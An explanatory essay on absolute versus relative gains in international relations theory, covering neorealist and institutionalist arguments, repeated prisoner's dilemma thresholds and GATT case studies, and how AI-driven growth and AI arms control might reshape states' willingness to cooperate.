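# Relative versus absolute gains among states, and what advanced AI changes

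## What absolute and relative gains are, and why AI raises the question again

In the study of international relations, absolute gains and relative gains are two ways of counting what a state gets from cooperating with another state. Suppose two states, A and B, are equal in every respect, and each holds 100 units of wealth. They can sign an agreement, such as a trade deal, that gives A 10 more units and B 14 more. Without it, neither gets anything. Should A sign?

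One answer is yes, because 110 is more than 100. A's absolute gain is how much more A has with the deal than it would have had without it, which here is 10. A government that counts this way signs any agreement that leaves its country better off, and it would sign this one even if B stood to gain 50 instead of 14.

Another answer is that it depends on what B might do with the extra 4. A's relative gain is its gain compared with B's from the same deal. A gains 10 and B gains 14, so A began as B's equal but will end up 4 behind. If B is a close friend, A has little reason to mind. But if B is a rival that could spend the extra 4 on its army, A may end up richer and less safe, and its government could reasonably prefer no deal.

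One state can gain less than another from a deal and still be ahead overall. Had B started with 50, the same agreement would leave A with 110 and B with 64. A would still gain less than B, and its lead would shrink from 50 to 46, but it would remain far ahead.

### Gap, ratio and share

Relative position has three common measures. The gap is the difference between two states' holdings, the ratio is one state's holdings divided by the other's, and the share is one state's fraction of the total. For A and B, which each start with 100, the measures are as follows.

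| | A holds | B holds | Gap | Ratio (B to A) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| After the deal | 110 | 114 | 4 | 1.04 | 49.1% |
| After both then grow tenfold | 1,100 | 1,140 | 40 | 1.04 | 49.1% |

The last row matters most for what follows. When both states grow tenfold, the gap between them also grows tenfold, but the ratio and the share stay the same. A therefore appears to have fallen much further behind if we measure the gap, but not if we measure the ratio.

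The essay *gradual paths to collective flourishing* gives a starker version, in which Alice owns 2 units, Bob owns 1, and everyone's resources double each year. After ten years Alice has 2,048 and Bob has 1,024. Her lead has grown from 1 unit to 1,024, but she is still twice as rich as Bob. The essay suggests that this may be acceptable if everybody is firmly on the same path of growth. But it is about parties whose technology gives them good reason to trust that agreements will hold, and states mostly lack such technology.

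The measures can move in opposite directions. If a poor state with 100 grows by 60 percent and a rich state with 200 grows by 40 percent, they end up with 160 and 280. The gap widens from 100 to 120, but the ratio of rich to poor falls from 2 to 1.75 and the poor state's share of the total rises from 33 to 36 percent. With only two states, a state's share always rises when its ratio to the other rises. This is not always true with three. If the third state grows while the first two do not, the first two each lose share, but the ratio between them stays the same.

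The measure a government should watch depends on what it fears. If the side with the larger army wins wars, the ratio is the natural choice. If some decisive weapon has a fixed price, the gap may matter more, since a surplus of 40 can cover a price that a surplus of 4 could not.

### Anarchy, the prisoner's dilemma and zero-sum games

Few companies would turn down a profit of 10 because their partner was going to make 14. Courts can hold the partner to the contract, and police can stop it from using its profit to harm the company. States have no authority above them that can enforce agreements or protect them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Anarchy allows for cooperation as well as conflict. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) lists war alongside concert among powers, arms races alongside arms control, and trade wars alongside tariff truces.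 But because states cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher body, they cannot guarantee that they will keep their word.

A therefore worries both that B might cheat on the agreement and that B might honour it fully but gain more than A.

The standard model of cheating is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented around 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below, with player A's listed first in each pair, come from Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

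| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does. The same holds for B, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Axelrod's example is two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would be better off if both removed their barriers, but each does better by keeping its own whatever the other does.

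In this matrix, mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Only the temptation to defect and the fear that the other will defect keep them from cooperating. The deal that gives A 10 and B 14 poses the other problem. A can hesitate because B gains more, even if A is certain that B will keep its word.

If the players in the matrix care only about the difference between their payoffs, the dilemma becomes a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. The value of each cell to A is then A's payoff minus B's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0 to A, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5, and cooperating with a defector is worth minus 5. Moving together from defection to cooperation raises both players' original payoffs from 1 to 3 but leaves the difference at 0, so neither has any reason to do it.

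People usually picture a zero-sum game as a pie of fixed size, where a bigger slice for one person means a smaller slice for someone else. Lecture slides from MIT apply that picture to security: each state has some amount of it, and when one gains, others must lose. Wealth is different, since the agreement between A and B creates 24 units that did not exist before. The same agreement can therefore be positive-sum in wealth and zero-sum in security.

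Economists call a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off a Pareto improvement. The deal is one if we count only wealth. So is a deal that gives A 1 and B 23, because the concept sets no standard for how the parties should divide what they create. But the original deal may not be a Pareto improvement if we count everything A cares about. If the safety A loses because of B's extra 4 matters more to A than the comfort it gains from its own 10, the deal leaves A worse off. Much of the disagreement between those who focus on absolute gains and those who focus on relative gains is about how often that happens.

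Some political scientists think the contrast is badly drawn. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that draws on the work of R. Harrison Wagner and Robert Powell, treats the question as a bargaining problem. It argues that states can divide any good important enough to fight over, and that one side's gain in the division is the other's loss, so all gains are relative. This is partly right. Once A and B know that signing will produce 24 units, how to split them is a zero-sum question, and A would be foolish not to ask for 12. But bargaining sometimes ends with a single offer. If B will accept nothing less than 14, A still has to decide whether 10 is better than nothing. A should accept if it counts absolute gains, but refuse if it counts only relative gains, because the deal would leave it 4 units behind B.

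### Where the dispute came from

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, founded neorealism with *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Neorealism is the theory that anarchy makes states guard their security and their position relative to others. Waltz wrote that insecure states with a chance to cooperate must ask "Who will gain more?" rather than "Will both of us gain?" If the gain is split two to one, the state with the larger share may use it for a policy meant to damage or destroy the other. Joseph Grieco later quoted this passage in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Waltz thought this concern could block a deal even if neither side was malicious, because neither can be sure what the other will want later.

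In the early 1980s a group of scholars accepted Waltz's premises that states are self-interested and live under anarchy, but were more hopeful about cooperation. Axelrod asked "Under what conditions will cooperation emerge in a world of egoists without central authority?", and Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that realists were too gloomy even on their own assumptions. Their position, neoliberal institutionalism, holds that such states can still cooperate for mutual gain with help from institutions. Grieco gave the realist reply in 1988, arguing in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that the new theory had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. He argued that states also fear a partner will gain more and grow stronger, which a model concerned only with cheating leaves out. Scholars then turned to formal models of when relative gains matter more and when they matter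 less. In 1993 Grieco, Powell and Snidal were still disagreeing, in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, about what those models had left out.

### Why AI revives the dispute

The hope that growth will stop states quarrelling over their shares is older than AI. Ernst Haas, a scholar of European integration, thought in the 1960s that West European governments were arguing less about slices of the pie and more about "the means for increasing the overall size of the pastry". AI could make the increase much larger. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, asked what would become of the incentive to fight if humanity had a thousand times its present resources. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI-driven growth might promote peace by easing tensions, encouraging countries to liberalise, and largely removing scarcity as a source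 of conflict. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly all human mental work, could also supply information and help monitor arms control agreements, which bears directly on the fear of cheating. The paper adds that the growth depends on overcoming physical limits on resources, and that there are doubts about whether AI can bring change that fast. Jens Jørund Tyssedal, in a forthcoming article that the paper cites, calls abundance a mirage and argues that AI cannot end scarcity.

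The same technology may also change which states are strong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from premises close to Waltz's, that states with no central authority above them look to their own strength and try to preserve their relative power. AI threatens that effort because automated labour could become the main source of economic competitiveness and because a state could use AI to dominate its rivals militarily. In most earlier trade disputes, turning a slightly larger gain into a dangerous army was a long process. With AI, much the same product may make a country both richer and more dangerous.

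A lead in AI may also grow by itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on verification devices for AI chips, describes a feedback loop in which a state with better AI uses it to develop still better AI and other technologies, quickly shifting the balance of power. Economic growth could have a similar effect. In the table above, tenfold growth left the ratio between A and B unchanged because both states multiplied their holdings by the same number over the same period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate of growth itself rises over time. If two countries follow the same superexponential path, the one slightly ahead is always growing at a faster rate, so the ratio between them widens along with the gap.

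The deal between A and B shows how the promise and the threat of AI can arrive together. Suppose AI makes the agreement a thousand times as productive, so that it gives A 10,000 and B 14,000. A now holds 10,100, which is 101 times what it started with, and B holds 14,100. In the original deal B ended up about 4 percent richer than A; now it is about 40 percent richer, and A's share of the total has dropped from 49 to 42 percent. When both states grew tenfold, their relative position stayed the same because growth multiplied what each already had. Here the new wealth is so much larger than the old that their relative position depends almost entirely on how they split it. A's citizens would find it hard to regret signing, but its defence ministry might regret it very much because B is now so much richer than A.

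How much the ministry should worry depends on what B can do with its lead. The paper on verification devices distinguishes two assurances that states might want from one another. The first is that AI development will leave the balance of power among the major states roughly as it is. The second is that, even if the balance shifts, no state's AI will threaten the sovereignty of the others, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A government that could rely on the second assurance would have much less reason to refuse the 10,000.

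AI thus raises two questions about the gains of states. The first is whether a larger total gain weakens the concern with relative position, so that A signs gladly once the gains are large enough. The second is under what conditions that concern dominates, so that A turns down an enormous gain because B's is larger.

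## The institutionalist case: states can cooperate for absolute gains

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted the realists' premise of anarchy and treated each state as a rational egoist, which ranks outcomes by its own welfare and chooses the best one available. He chose these assumptions because critics often accused writers on international institutions of relying on unstated idealism about what governments want, and he hoped to show that cooperation can benefit even governments with no concern for the common good.

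Keohane did not expect self-interested governments to agree automatically. He thought harmony, in which each state's selfish policy already suits everyone else, was rare. Cooperation starts from conflict, when governments find one another's policies obstructive and negotiate changes. Even friendly trading partners quarrel, because each protects its politically influential industries and shifts the cost of adjustment to other countries.

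In the deal between A and B, an egoist of this kind worries about cheating but doesn't mind B gaining more. Keohane conceded that some governments want "positional goods" such as high status, and may turn down a profitable deal because it helps others more. Grieco would object that this is the normal case under anarchy. Keohane treated it as one of several sources of discord and focused mostly on cheating and the uncertainty around it.

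### When cheating does not pay

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both sides defect. But governments negotiate continuously over money, trade and energy and expect this to continue, so a government deciding whether to cheat has to consider how others would respond in later rounds.

Suppose A and B play round after round, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let T be the payoff to defecting alone, R the payoff to mutual cooperation and P the payoff to mutual defection. In Axelrod's matrix these are 5, 3 and 1. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's.

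If A always cooperates, it receives R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1 − δ). If A defects now, it receives T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If A cheats, it gains 2 extra units now but loses 2 in each later round, so whether cheating benefits A depends on how much it values those later rounds.

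| Weight on the future (δ) | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The weight combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round. If a government values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's but sees only an even chance that the relationship will last that long, its weight is 0.45 and it will cheat.

A weight above the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is still the best reply, however patient both are. The punishment also does not have to last for ever. Keohane drew on Axelrod's work on tit for tat, a milder rule under which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Tit for tat does well in many settings if the players value the future enough.

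### What institutions add

Among institutions, Keohane was most interested in regimes, the shared principles, rules and procedures that govern one area of policy. His standard example was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization. A regime has no police, so its members have to punish rule-breakers themselves. But a regime can change how much governments know about one another and what they stand to lose from each course of action.

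To explain the value of information, Keohane borrowed the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars. Sellers know which cars are defective and buyers do not, so buyers offer less than a good car is worth, and owners of good cars keep them. A state that intends to keep its promises has a similar problem, because its partners cannot tell it apart from one that does not. Regimes help by setting standards by which governments can judge one another's conduct, and often by having a secretariat that gives every member the same figures, which makes a good reputation worth protecting. Keohane also thought that a leaky government like that of the United States had an advantage over a secretive one, because foreigners could see whether its officials supported a deal.

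Monitoring matters because the threshold assumes that A notices B's defection after one round. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, replaced the round with a detection lag, the time before the other side notices cheating and responds. The formula for the threshold stays the same, but δ becomes the weight a state puts on payoffs that arrive after the lag. If a state discounts the future at 10 percent a year and the payoffs are 5, 3 and 1, cooperation can last with a lag of up to almost seven years. If cheating yields 21 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the maximum lag falls to about one year.

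Arms control in the Cold War broadly fits this. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors because it expected them to spy, and the negotiations were not serious. The 1963 test ban covered atmospheric tests, which each side could easily detect, but not underground tests, which would have required inspectors. Reconnaissance satellites then let the two powers bargain over missiles in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which produced a treaty in 1972.

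Linking issues increases the penalty for cheating. Under GATT, a discriminatory tariff that might otherwise have annoyed one trading partner becomes a violation that affects many other dealings. Suppose δ is 0.45, too low for cooperation in the original game. A and B also deal on a second issue with the same payoffs, except that the payoff for defecting alone is only 4. If a defection on either issue ends cooperation on both, a cheat will defect on both at once, gaining 3 now and losing 4 in each later round. The threshold for cooperation on both issues is 3/7, or about 0.43, so both agreements hold. Linking two identical issues would not lower the threshold, because the gain from cheating would double along with the later losses.

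Regimes also make bargaining easier. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that when one private party's activity harms another, the two can negotiate a solution without a government imposing one. In Keohane's illustration, soot from a paint factory dirties a laundry's washing. Stopping the soot would cost the factory $10,000, and drying indoors would cost the laundry $20,000, so both gain if the laundry pays the factory a sum in between to stop. But Coase assumed clear legal rights, full information and no transaction costs, and world politics offers none of these. Regimes partly substitute for them. Governments that have accepted GATT's rules don't have to argue over basic principles for every tariff, and a ministry that handles several issues under one regime can trade a concession on one for a gain on another.

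It is harder to establish how far such rules restrain governments. Keohane noted that American protection of manufacturers consisted largely of "voluntary" limits, which the United States negotiated with exporting countries. Import quotas would have needed no negotiation and brought in more money, but the voluntary limits got around GATT's rules without openly breaking them. The rules evidently influenced how the United States protected its industries but did not stop it from doing so.

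### Disputes over who gets what

All this concerns cheating. Early institutionalists had said much less about how states divide their gains, as Keohane and Martin (1995) admitted in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to John Mearsheimer, a realist who thought institutions had minimal influence on what states do. But Keohane and Martin denied that disputes over division make institutions irrelevant. Two states can usually cooperate in several ways and may disagree about which is best, so they may fail to reach an agreement even if neither would ever cheat.

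An institution can help by making one of the possible agreements stand out, so that each side expects the other to settle on it. It can also reveal who is gaining what, for example by publishing what allies spend on their armed forces, and help even out the gains over time. State A has less reason to resent getting 10 against state B's 14 this year if it can verify that the next agreement will reverse the figures. On this view, the more states worry about how gains are divided, the more useful institutions are to them. Keohane and Martin accepted that institutions will not matter between two states whose interests conflict completely.

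An even division also makes an agreement easier to enforce. Suppose mutual cooperation gives one side 4 and the other 2, instead of 3 each. The threshold for the side with 2 is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75, because it has less to lose by cheating. Fearon likewise found in his model that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to sustain. The disadvantaged side here cheats because its own share is small, not because it cares what its partner gets.

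Keohane and Martin also applied the theory beyond economics. Axelrod and Keohane had argued in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that one framework could cover both trade and security, though military affairs show more of the features of anarchy. If, as realists hold, states that are uncertain about one another's intentions must plan for the worst, reliable information should be even more valuable to a defence ministry than to a trade ministry.

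The evidence that institutions change behaviour is suggestive. Keohane and Martin cited Ronald Mitchell's work on oil pollution at sea, which found that compliance depended on the kind of rule, and that rules about ships' tanks sharply affected deliberate dumping. They also cited Martin's study of the Falklands War of 1982, when members of the European Community joined Britain in sanctions against Argentina after the issue was linked to the Community's budget. States build institutions where they already expect to cooperate, so it is hard to separate an institution's effect from the interests behind it. Mitchell partly avoids this problem by comparing different rules within one field, but oil dumping threatens no state's survival, so his result may not apply to arms.

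### A long future also rewards holding out

In the repeated game, cooperation is easier to sustain the more states value future payoffs. Fearon showed that valuing the future can also make agreement harder to reach. States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and the longer it will last, the more reason they have to hold out for good terms.

His model has two stages. The states first bargain over two possible deals, one favouring each side, and each waits for the other to give in. Once one does, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. If neither deal would be enforceable, the states have no reason to bargain seriously. If both would be, a patient state has more to gain by holding out, because the better terms will benefit it for years, and less to lose, because giving in tomorrow is almost as good as giving in today.

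Suppose the better deal is worth 1 a year to a state, the worse deal is worth 0, and each side loses 5 a year without a deal. If both discount the future at 10 percent a year and neither gives in at the outset, the expected delay is one year. At 5 percent it is two years, and at 1 percent it is ten. This result assumes that only two deals are available. When states can propose any compromise and know how much the other loses from delay, in most models they agree immediately. When they don't know this, long delays can return, because a state may hold out to show that it can withstand the delay.

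Trade negotiations often follow this pattern. In GATT's Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. Fearon also suggested that the model could explain the early nuclear arms race. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles and President Eisenhower knew that the race was costly, but they expected the Soviet Union to give in first.

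A state that behaves this way may care only about its own gain. If A rejects 10 today because it hopes for 12 tomorrow, it may simply prefer 12 to 10, and it would hold out in the same way against a close ally. A better test of whether A cares about relative gains is to offer it a choice between a deal that gives A 10 and B 14 and a deal that gives each of them 9. A state that counts only its own gain takes the 10, while a state that fears B's lead may take the 9.

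Fearon set a similar standard for historical cases. A historian who claims that fear of relative gains blocked a deal must show that leaders expected the other side to turn its larger gain into military threats or economic extortion. Fearon found little such evidence in the best-known studies of trade disputes among the United States, Europe and Japan. He also asked why states with this fear could not divide the gains to preserve the balance between them. A and B could take 12 each. If they fail to agree on such a division, the cause may be the bargaining itself, or great caution about gains neither side can predict.

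### What the case requires of AI

Larger gains alone do not make cheating less attractive. If AI multiplies T, R and P by a thousand, the threshold stays at 0.5, because the temptation grows as fast as the reward. The expected delay in Fearon's model does not change either, because the gain from holding out and the loss from waiting grow in the same proportion. Whether the institutionalist case applies to AI therefore depends on the conditions under which states deal with one another.

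Each government must be able to detect violations in time to respond. Satellites let states verify missile limits, and verification devices on AI chips could do the same for an AI agreement, provided that states accept them and cannot evade them. Detection may need to be much faster than it was for missiles. If a few months of secret development bring a large advantage, T is high, and an inspection system that takes a year to find a violation may not deter anyone.

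Cooperation also depends on states expecting to keep dealing with each other. Chip sales, safety standards and access to models can be negotiated repeatedly, much as tariffs are. But a government that expects the AI contest to be over in three years will give little weight to what its partners might do after that.

Finally, cooperation requires that no single defection can end the game. The threat of punishment works because the injured side can still defect in return and reduce the cheat's payoff from T to P. If one breach gives the cheat a lead that nobody can contest, it collects T in every later round. Since T is larger than R, cooperation is then the worse choice however patient the state is. Fearon noted a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state can eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them, so that nobody can retaliate.

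## The neorealist case: states fear being outgained

The institutionalists took anarchy to mean that nobody enforces agreements between states. Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that nobody protects states either, and that this was worse, because a state whose partner turns on it can lose its territory or its independence.

He argues that because no one protects a state, its safety depends on how its capabilities compare with those of others. It cannot know what other states will want later, and today's partner may be an enemy in ten years. In the meantime, the partner can turn its gains from cooperation into weapons or into leverage in the next negotiation. A state therefore has to consider its partner's gain as well as its own, and it may refuse a deal that would make it richer because its partner would gain more. If A knew that B would always be friendly, or that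 B could never turn its 14 into anything dangerous, the argument would fail and A would sign.

Grieco called such states "defensive positionalists", meaning they mainly want to stop others from improving their relative position. He concluded that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its part in it if it believes its partners gain relatively more, even when its own gains are large. Taken literally, this rule has A reject a gain of 10 when B gains 14, and also a gain of 10,000 when B gains 10,001. Lieshout (1992) quotes and criticises the rule in *Neo-institutional realism*.

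### How much a state minds

Grieco also gave a formula, which is less strict than the rule. Let V be A's gain from a deal and W its partner's gain. An institutionalist state values the deal at V. Grieco's state values it at

U = V − k(W − V),

where k is its sensitivity to relative gains, the weight it puts on the gap between its partner's gain and its own. In the deal that gives A 10 and B 14, the gap is 4 and U is 10 − 4k. A accepts if U is above zero, which means that k must be below V/(W − V), here 10/4 or 2.5. At k = 1 the deal is worth 6 to A. At k = 3 it is worth −2, and A would rather have nothing.

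The more unequal the gains, the lower k must be for A to sign. If B gained 11, A would sign at any k below 10. If B gained 20, k would have to be below 1, and if B gained 50, it would have to be below 0.25.

Lieshout noticed that the formula and the rule conflict. In his example, a state gains 25 and its partner gains 60. Under the rule, the state should refuse, but at k = 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. Grieco had meant k to show why cooperation is hard, yet a state with a modest k accepts many deals that his rule forbids. The formula is more plausible, since the rule amounts to an infinitely large k. Grieco moved towards the formula in 1990, when he wrote that states hold back if gaps in gains "substantially" favour their partners.

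Grieco allowed k to vary. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his 1990 book, k is lower between long-term allies that face a common enemy, and higher if a state is already in relative decline or if the gains convert easily into military strength. Because AI has military uses, it should make states more sensitive to gaps in gains than trade in wheat does.

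In 1988 Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies, but in 1990 he allowed an exception for states under a clear and immediate threat. The exception may be too narrow. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, pointed out that the United States benefited strategically during the Cold War when its allies grew larger and stronger. A state in that position may have a k below zero, which means it would prefer its ally to gain 14 rather than 10.

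### Relative gains and cheating

In a second 1988 article, Grieco added relative gains to the prisoner's dilemma. With Axelrod's payoffs, mutual cooperation is still worth 3 to each side and mutual defection is still worth 1, because the gains are equal. But when one state defects alone, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0, so the defector values the outcome at 5 + 5k and its partner values it at −5k.

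In the institutionalists' threshold for the repeated game, (T − R)/(T − P), the payoff to defecting alone (T) is now 5 + 5k, so the weight on the future must be at least

(2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k).

The table also gives the longest time cheating can go unnoticed before cooperation fails, assuming states discount the future at 10 percent a year.

| Sensitivity (k) | Required weight on the future | Longest detection lag |
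|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.9 years |
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.1 years |

Cooperation gets harder as k rises, and inspectors have to work faster. But the patience threshold never reaches 1, so states that are patient enough can still cooperate if they gain equally.

If the states gain unequally, patience may not help. Suppose mutual cooperation gives A 2 and B 4. A values this at 2 − 2k and still values mutual defection at 1, so it prefers mutual defection once k is above 0.5. Grieco called this amended deadlock. Better monitoring cannot make the agreement work, because A does not want it even if B keeps it perfectly.

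### Not falling behind and getting ahead

Grieco described states as defensive, but in his formula a state also benefits from getting ahead. If B gains less than A, then W − V is negative and the gap adds to U. Suppose A can impose an export ban that lowers A's payoff by 1 and B's by 5. The ban is worth −1 + 4k to A, so A imposes it at any k above 0.25, although both countries end up poorer. A state that only feared falling behind would count the gap only when B gained more, so it would not accept a loss to push B back.

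The threshold in the table rises because the formula gives A an extra 5k for getting ahead of a partner it has cheated. If A counts only gaps in B's favour, defecting alone is worth 5 again and the threshold returns to 0.5 whatever k is, so a purely defensive state is no more tempted to cheat than an institutionalist one.

A defensive state has more to fear from a partner that cheats, because cooperating alone lowers its payoff by 5k. Suppose A puts a weight of 0.9 on the future and doesn't know whether B will keep its word or defect from the start. A can try cooperating and stop if B defects. At k = 0, trying is worthwhile if A sees at least a 6 percent chance that B is honest. That threshold rises to 27 percent at k = 1 and 50 percent at k = 3. Defensive states therefore especially need good information about one another, which supports Keohane and Martin's view that institutions are more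 useful when states worry about relative gains.

Mearsheimer thought that states want to become more powerful than their rivals. He began with five assumptions: states have no authority above them, all of them have some ability to attack, none can be certain of another's intentions, they want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He inferred that states fear one another, rely on themselves and try to maximise their relative power. A state is safest as a hegemon, so much stronger than the others that its survival is almost guaranteed. Mearsheimer called his view offensive realism, in contrast to the defensive realism of Waltz and Grieco, who thought that states mainly want to preserve the existing balance of power.

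He still expected some cooperation. Germany and the Soviet Union joined forces against Poland in 1939, and the superpowers signed arms control agreements that roughly reflected the distribution of power between them. But he held that a state cares less about the size of its own gain than about doing better than its partner, "or at least no worse". Two states that each insist on doing better than the other cannot agree on any division of the gains. They can agree only if both settle for keeping their relative positions, or if they gain at the expense of a third state.

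Mearsheimer's inference that states that want to survive will want as much power as possible is open to doubt. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, argues that the theory depends on treating national survival as an absolute goal and neglects what economists know about scarcity. Governments have limited resources and several aims. A government that weighs safety against prosperity may accept a slightly higher risk of war to make the country much richer. It still cares about its rival's gains, but its k is finite, so it will sign an agreement if its own gain is large enough relative to the gap between their gains.

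An institutionalist might also reply that these fears are confined to military affairs, but Mearsheimer argued that they extend to trade because a state's military strength depends heavily on the size of its economy. If he is right, states should show concern with relative gains in trade negotiations, which is where Grieco looked for it.

### The Tokyo Round codes

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco studied the codes on non-tariff barriers that came out of GATT's Tokyo Round of negotiations (1973 to 1979). Non-tariff barriers are ways other than tariffs that governments keep out imports, such as product standards that favour domestic firms. He examined how far the members followed the codes, settled disputes and wrote further rules between 1980 and 1987. Conditions were good for cooperation because many of the members were advanced democracies that expected to go on trading with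 one another. The results below come from Knowt's notes.

| Code | What it covered | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Customs valuation | How officials value imports when they charge duty | Well |
| Import licensing | Permits that importers need | Well |
| Countervailing duties | Extra duties to offset a foreign subsidy | Well |
| Technical barriers | Product standards and testing | Partly |
| Anti-dumping | Duties on goods that foreign firms sell too cheaply | Partly |
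| Government procurement | Foreign firms' access to government contracts | Partly |
| Subsidies | Governments' aid to their own producers | Badly |

The rules on subsidies and on countervailing duties were two parts of a single code, and one part failed while the other worked.

The European Community cooperated readily on customs valuation, anti-dumping and countervailing duties, where it was content with its relative gains, but was much more reluctant about technical barriers, procurement and subsidies. Grieco traced much of this pattern to the Community's fear that the United States would gain more.

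On technical barriers, the Community interpreted the code as narrowly as it could. It believed the code suited the American system, in which private bodies help set standards, better than Europe's more centralised, government-run systems. On procurement, it refused to extend the code to state-owned enterprises. Europe had many of these and the United States fewer, so American firms would have gained many potential customers and European firms few. On subsidies, the Community blocked greater openness and limits on farm support because it expected American gains to come directly at Europe's expense.

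Smaller trading powers behaved similarly. Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked an agreement to close a loophole in the anti-dumping code. The agreement would have let the United States and the Community keep their existing systems while barring everyone else from creating new ones, and the three countries preferred weak rules for all.

Grieco argued that the conditions institutionalists say favour cooperation could not explain these results. The committees on subsidies and procurement were the most active, but their codes were among the least effective. The procurement code had the fewest members but only mixed success. The subsidies code had as many advanced democracies as the customs valuation code, which worked well. These comparisons are suggestive, but there are few codes, and a committee may be active because its members are quarrelling.

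His best evidence is that the Community received more contracts under the procurement code than it gave, and more information under the code on technical barriers, yet resisted deeper cooperation on both. A state that counted only its own gains should have wanted more cooperation. But the Community was not falling behind on those measures, so its resistance must have rested on what it expected from wider commitments.

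There are other explanations for the pattern. On subsidies, the Community expected to lose export earnings and see its producers suffer. This was an absolute loss, so a state that didn't care about American gains would have refused too. European farmers and firms that supplied state enterprises also had reason to oppose strong codes, while the rules on valuation and licensing probably threatened fewer of them. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, objected that Grieco had not tested domestic explanations of this kind against his own. Some of the resistance may also have been bargaining for better terms.

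It is even harder to show that the Community feared for its survival. The political scientist Robert Powell doubted that a relative loss to the United States could have affected the Community's survival, and Mearsheimer agreed. In a 1993 exchange with Powell, Grieco answered by counting economic motives as realist too. One comes from strategic trade theory, which holds that a government should help its firms get ahead of foreign rivals because this is the best way to make the country prosperous. A government with this motive cares about American gains because they may reduce its own future income, so it is still pursuing absolute gains. The Tokyo Round is fairly good evidence that governments compare their gains with others', but poor evidence that they do so because no one protects them.

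### What determines k

Because k is a free parameter, the formula can fit almost any decision. An analyst can say k was low if a state signs an unequal deal and high if it refuses. Grieco's list of conditions helps, but it gives no way to calculate k before the state decides. Unless someone can estimate k in advance, at least roughly, it describes a state's choice without explaining it.

Lieshout tried to explain k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, from the realists' own premises. He proposed that k rises the closer two states are in power and location. If A is far stronger than B, it can let B gain more without feeling threatened, and B has good reason to avoid a conflict it would lose. If they are evenly matched neighbours, even a small addition to B's strength may look dangerous to A. He also argued that k falls when the international system is predictable enough for states to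 form stable expectations about one another.

Others can check this explanation of k, though Lieshout did not test it. It is more convincing for the stronger state than for the weaker one, because a small country next to a much larger one may have little to gain from a quarrel but can still fear that its neighbour will become stronger.

Lieshout also objected that Grieco had neglected what happens without a deal. A state that expects a common enemy to destroy it will accept an ally's help even if the ally gains far more from the alliance. Measuring each state's gain against what it would have had without the deal removes much of this difficulty. Suppose B could earn 6 of its 14 without A. The deal then adds only 8 for B, less than A's 10, so A should sign however much it fears B. A government that wants to hold back a rival should first work out how much the rival would gain on its own.

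### Why states do not simply divide the gains equally

If A objects to gaining 10 while the other state gains 14, the two can change the division. Grieco accepted this. In a passage Milner quotes, he suggested that international arrangements may collapse because they fail to share gains and costs in a balanced way. Governments sometimes correct the balance with side payments. Ireland and Italy, for example, received subsidies for joining the European Monetary System, an exchange-rate arrangement centred on the German mark.

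In Grieco's formula, a small transfer from B can be enough to make A accept. At k = 3, A values the original deal at −2. Each unit that B hands over raises A's gain by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which adds 7 to A's value for the deal. B therefore has to hand over only about 0.3. If the two split the 24 equally, the gap is zero and A accepts at any k. So if states can predict the gains, transfer them and agree on how to measure them, there is always some division that both prefer to no deal.

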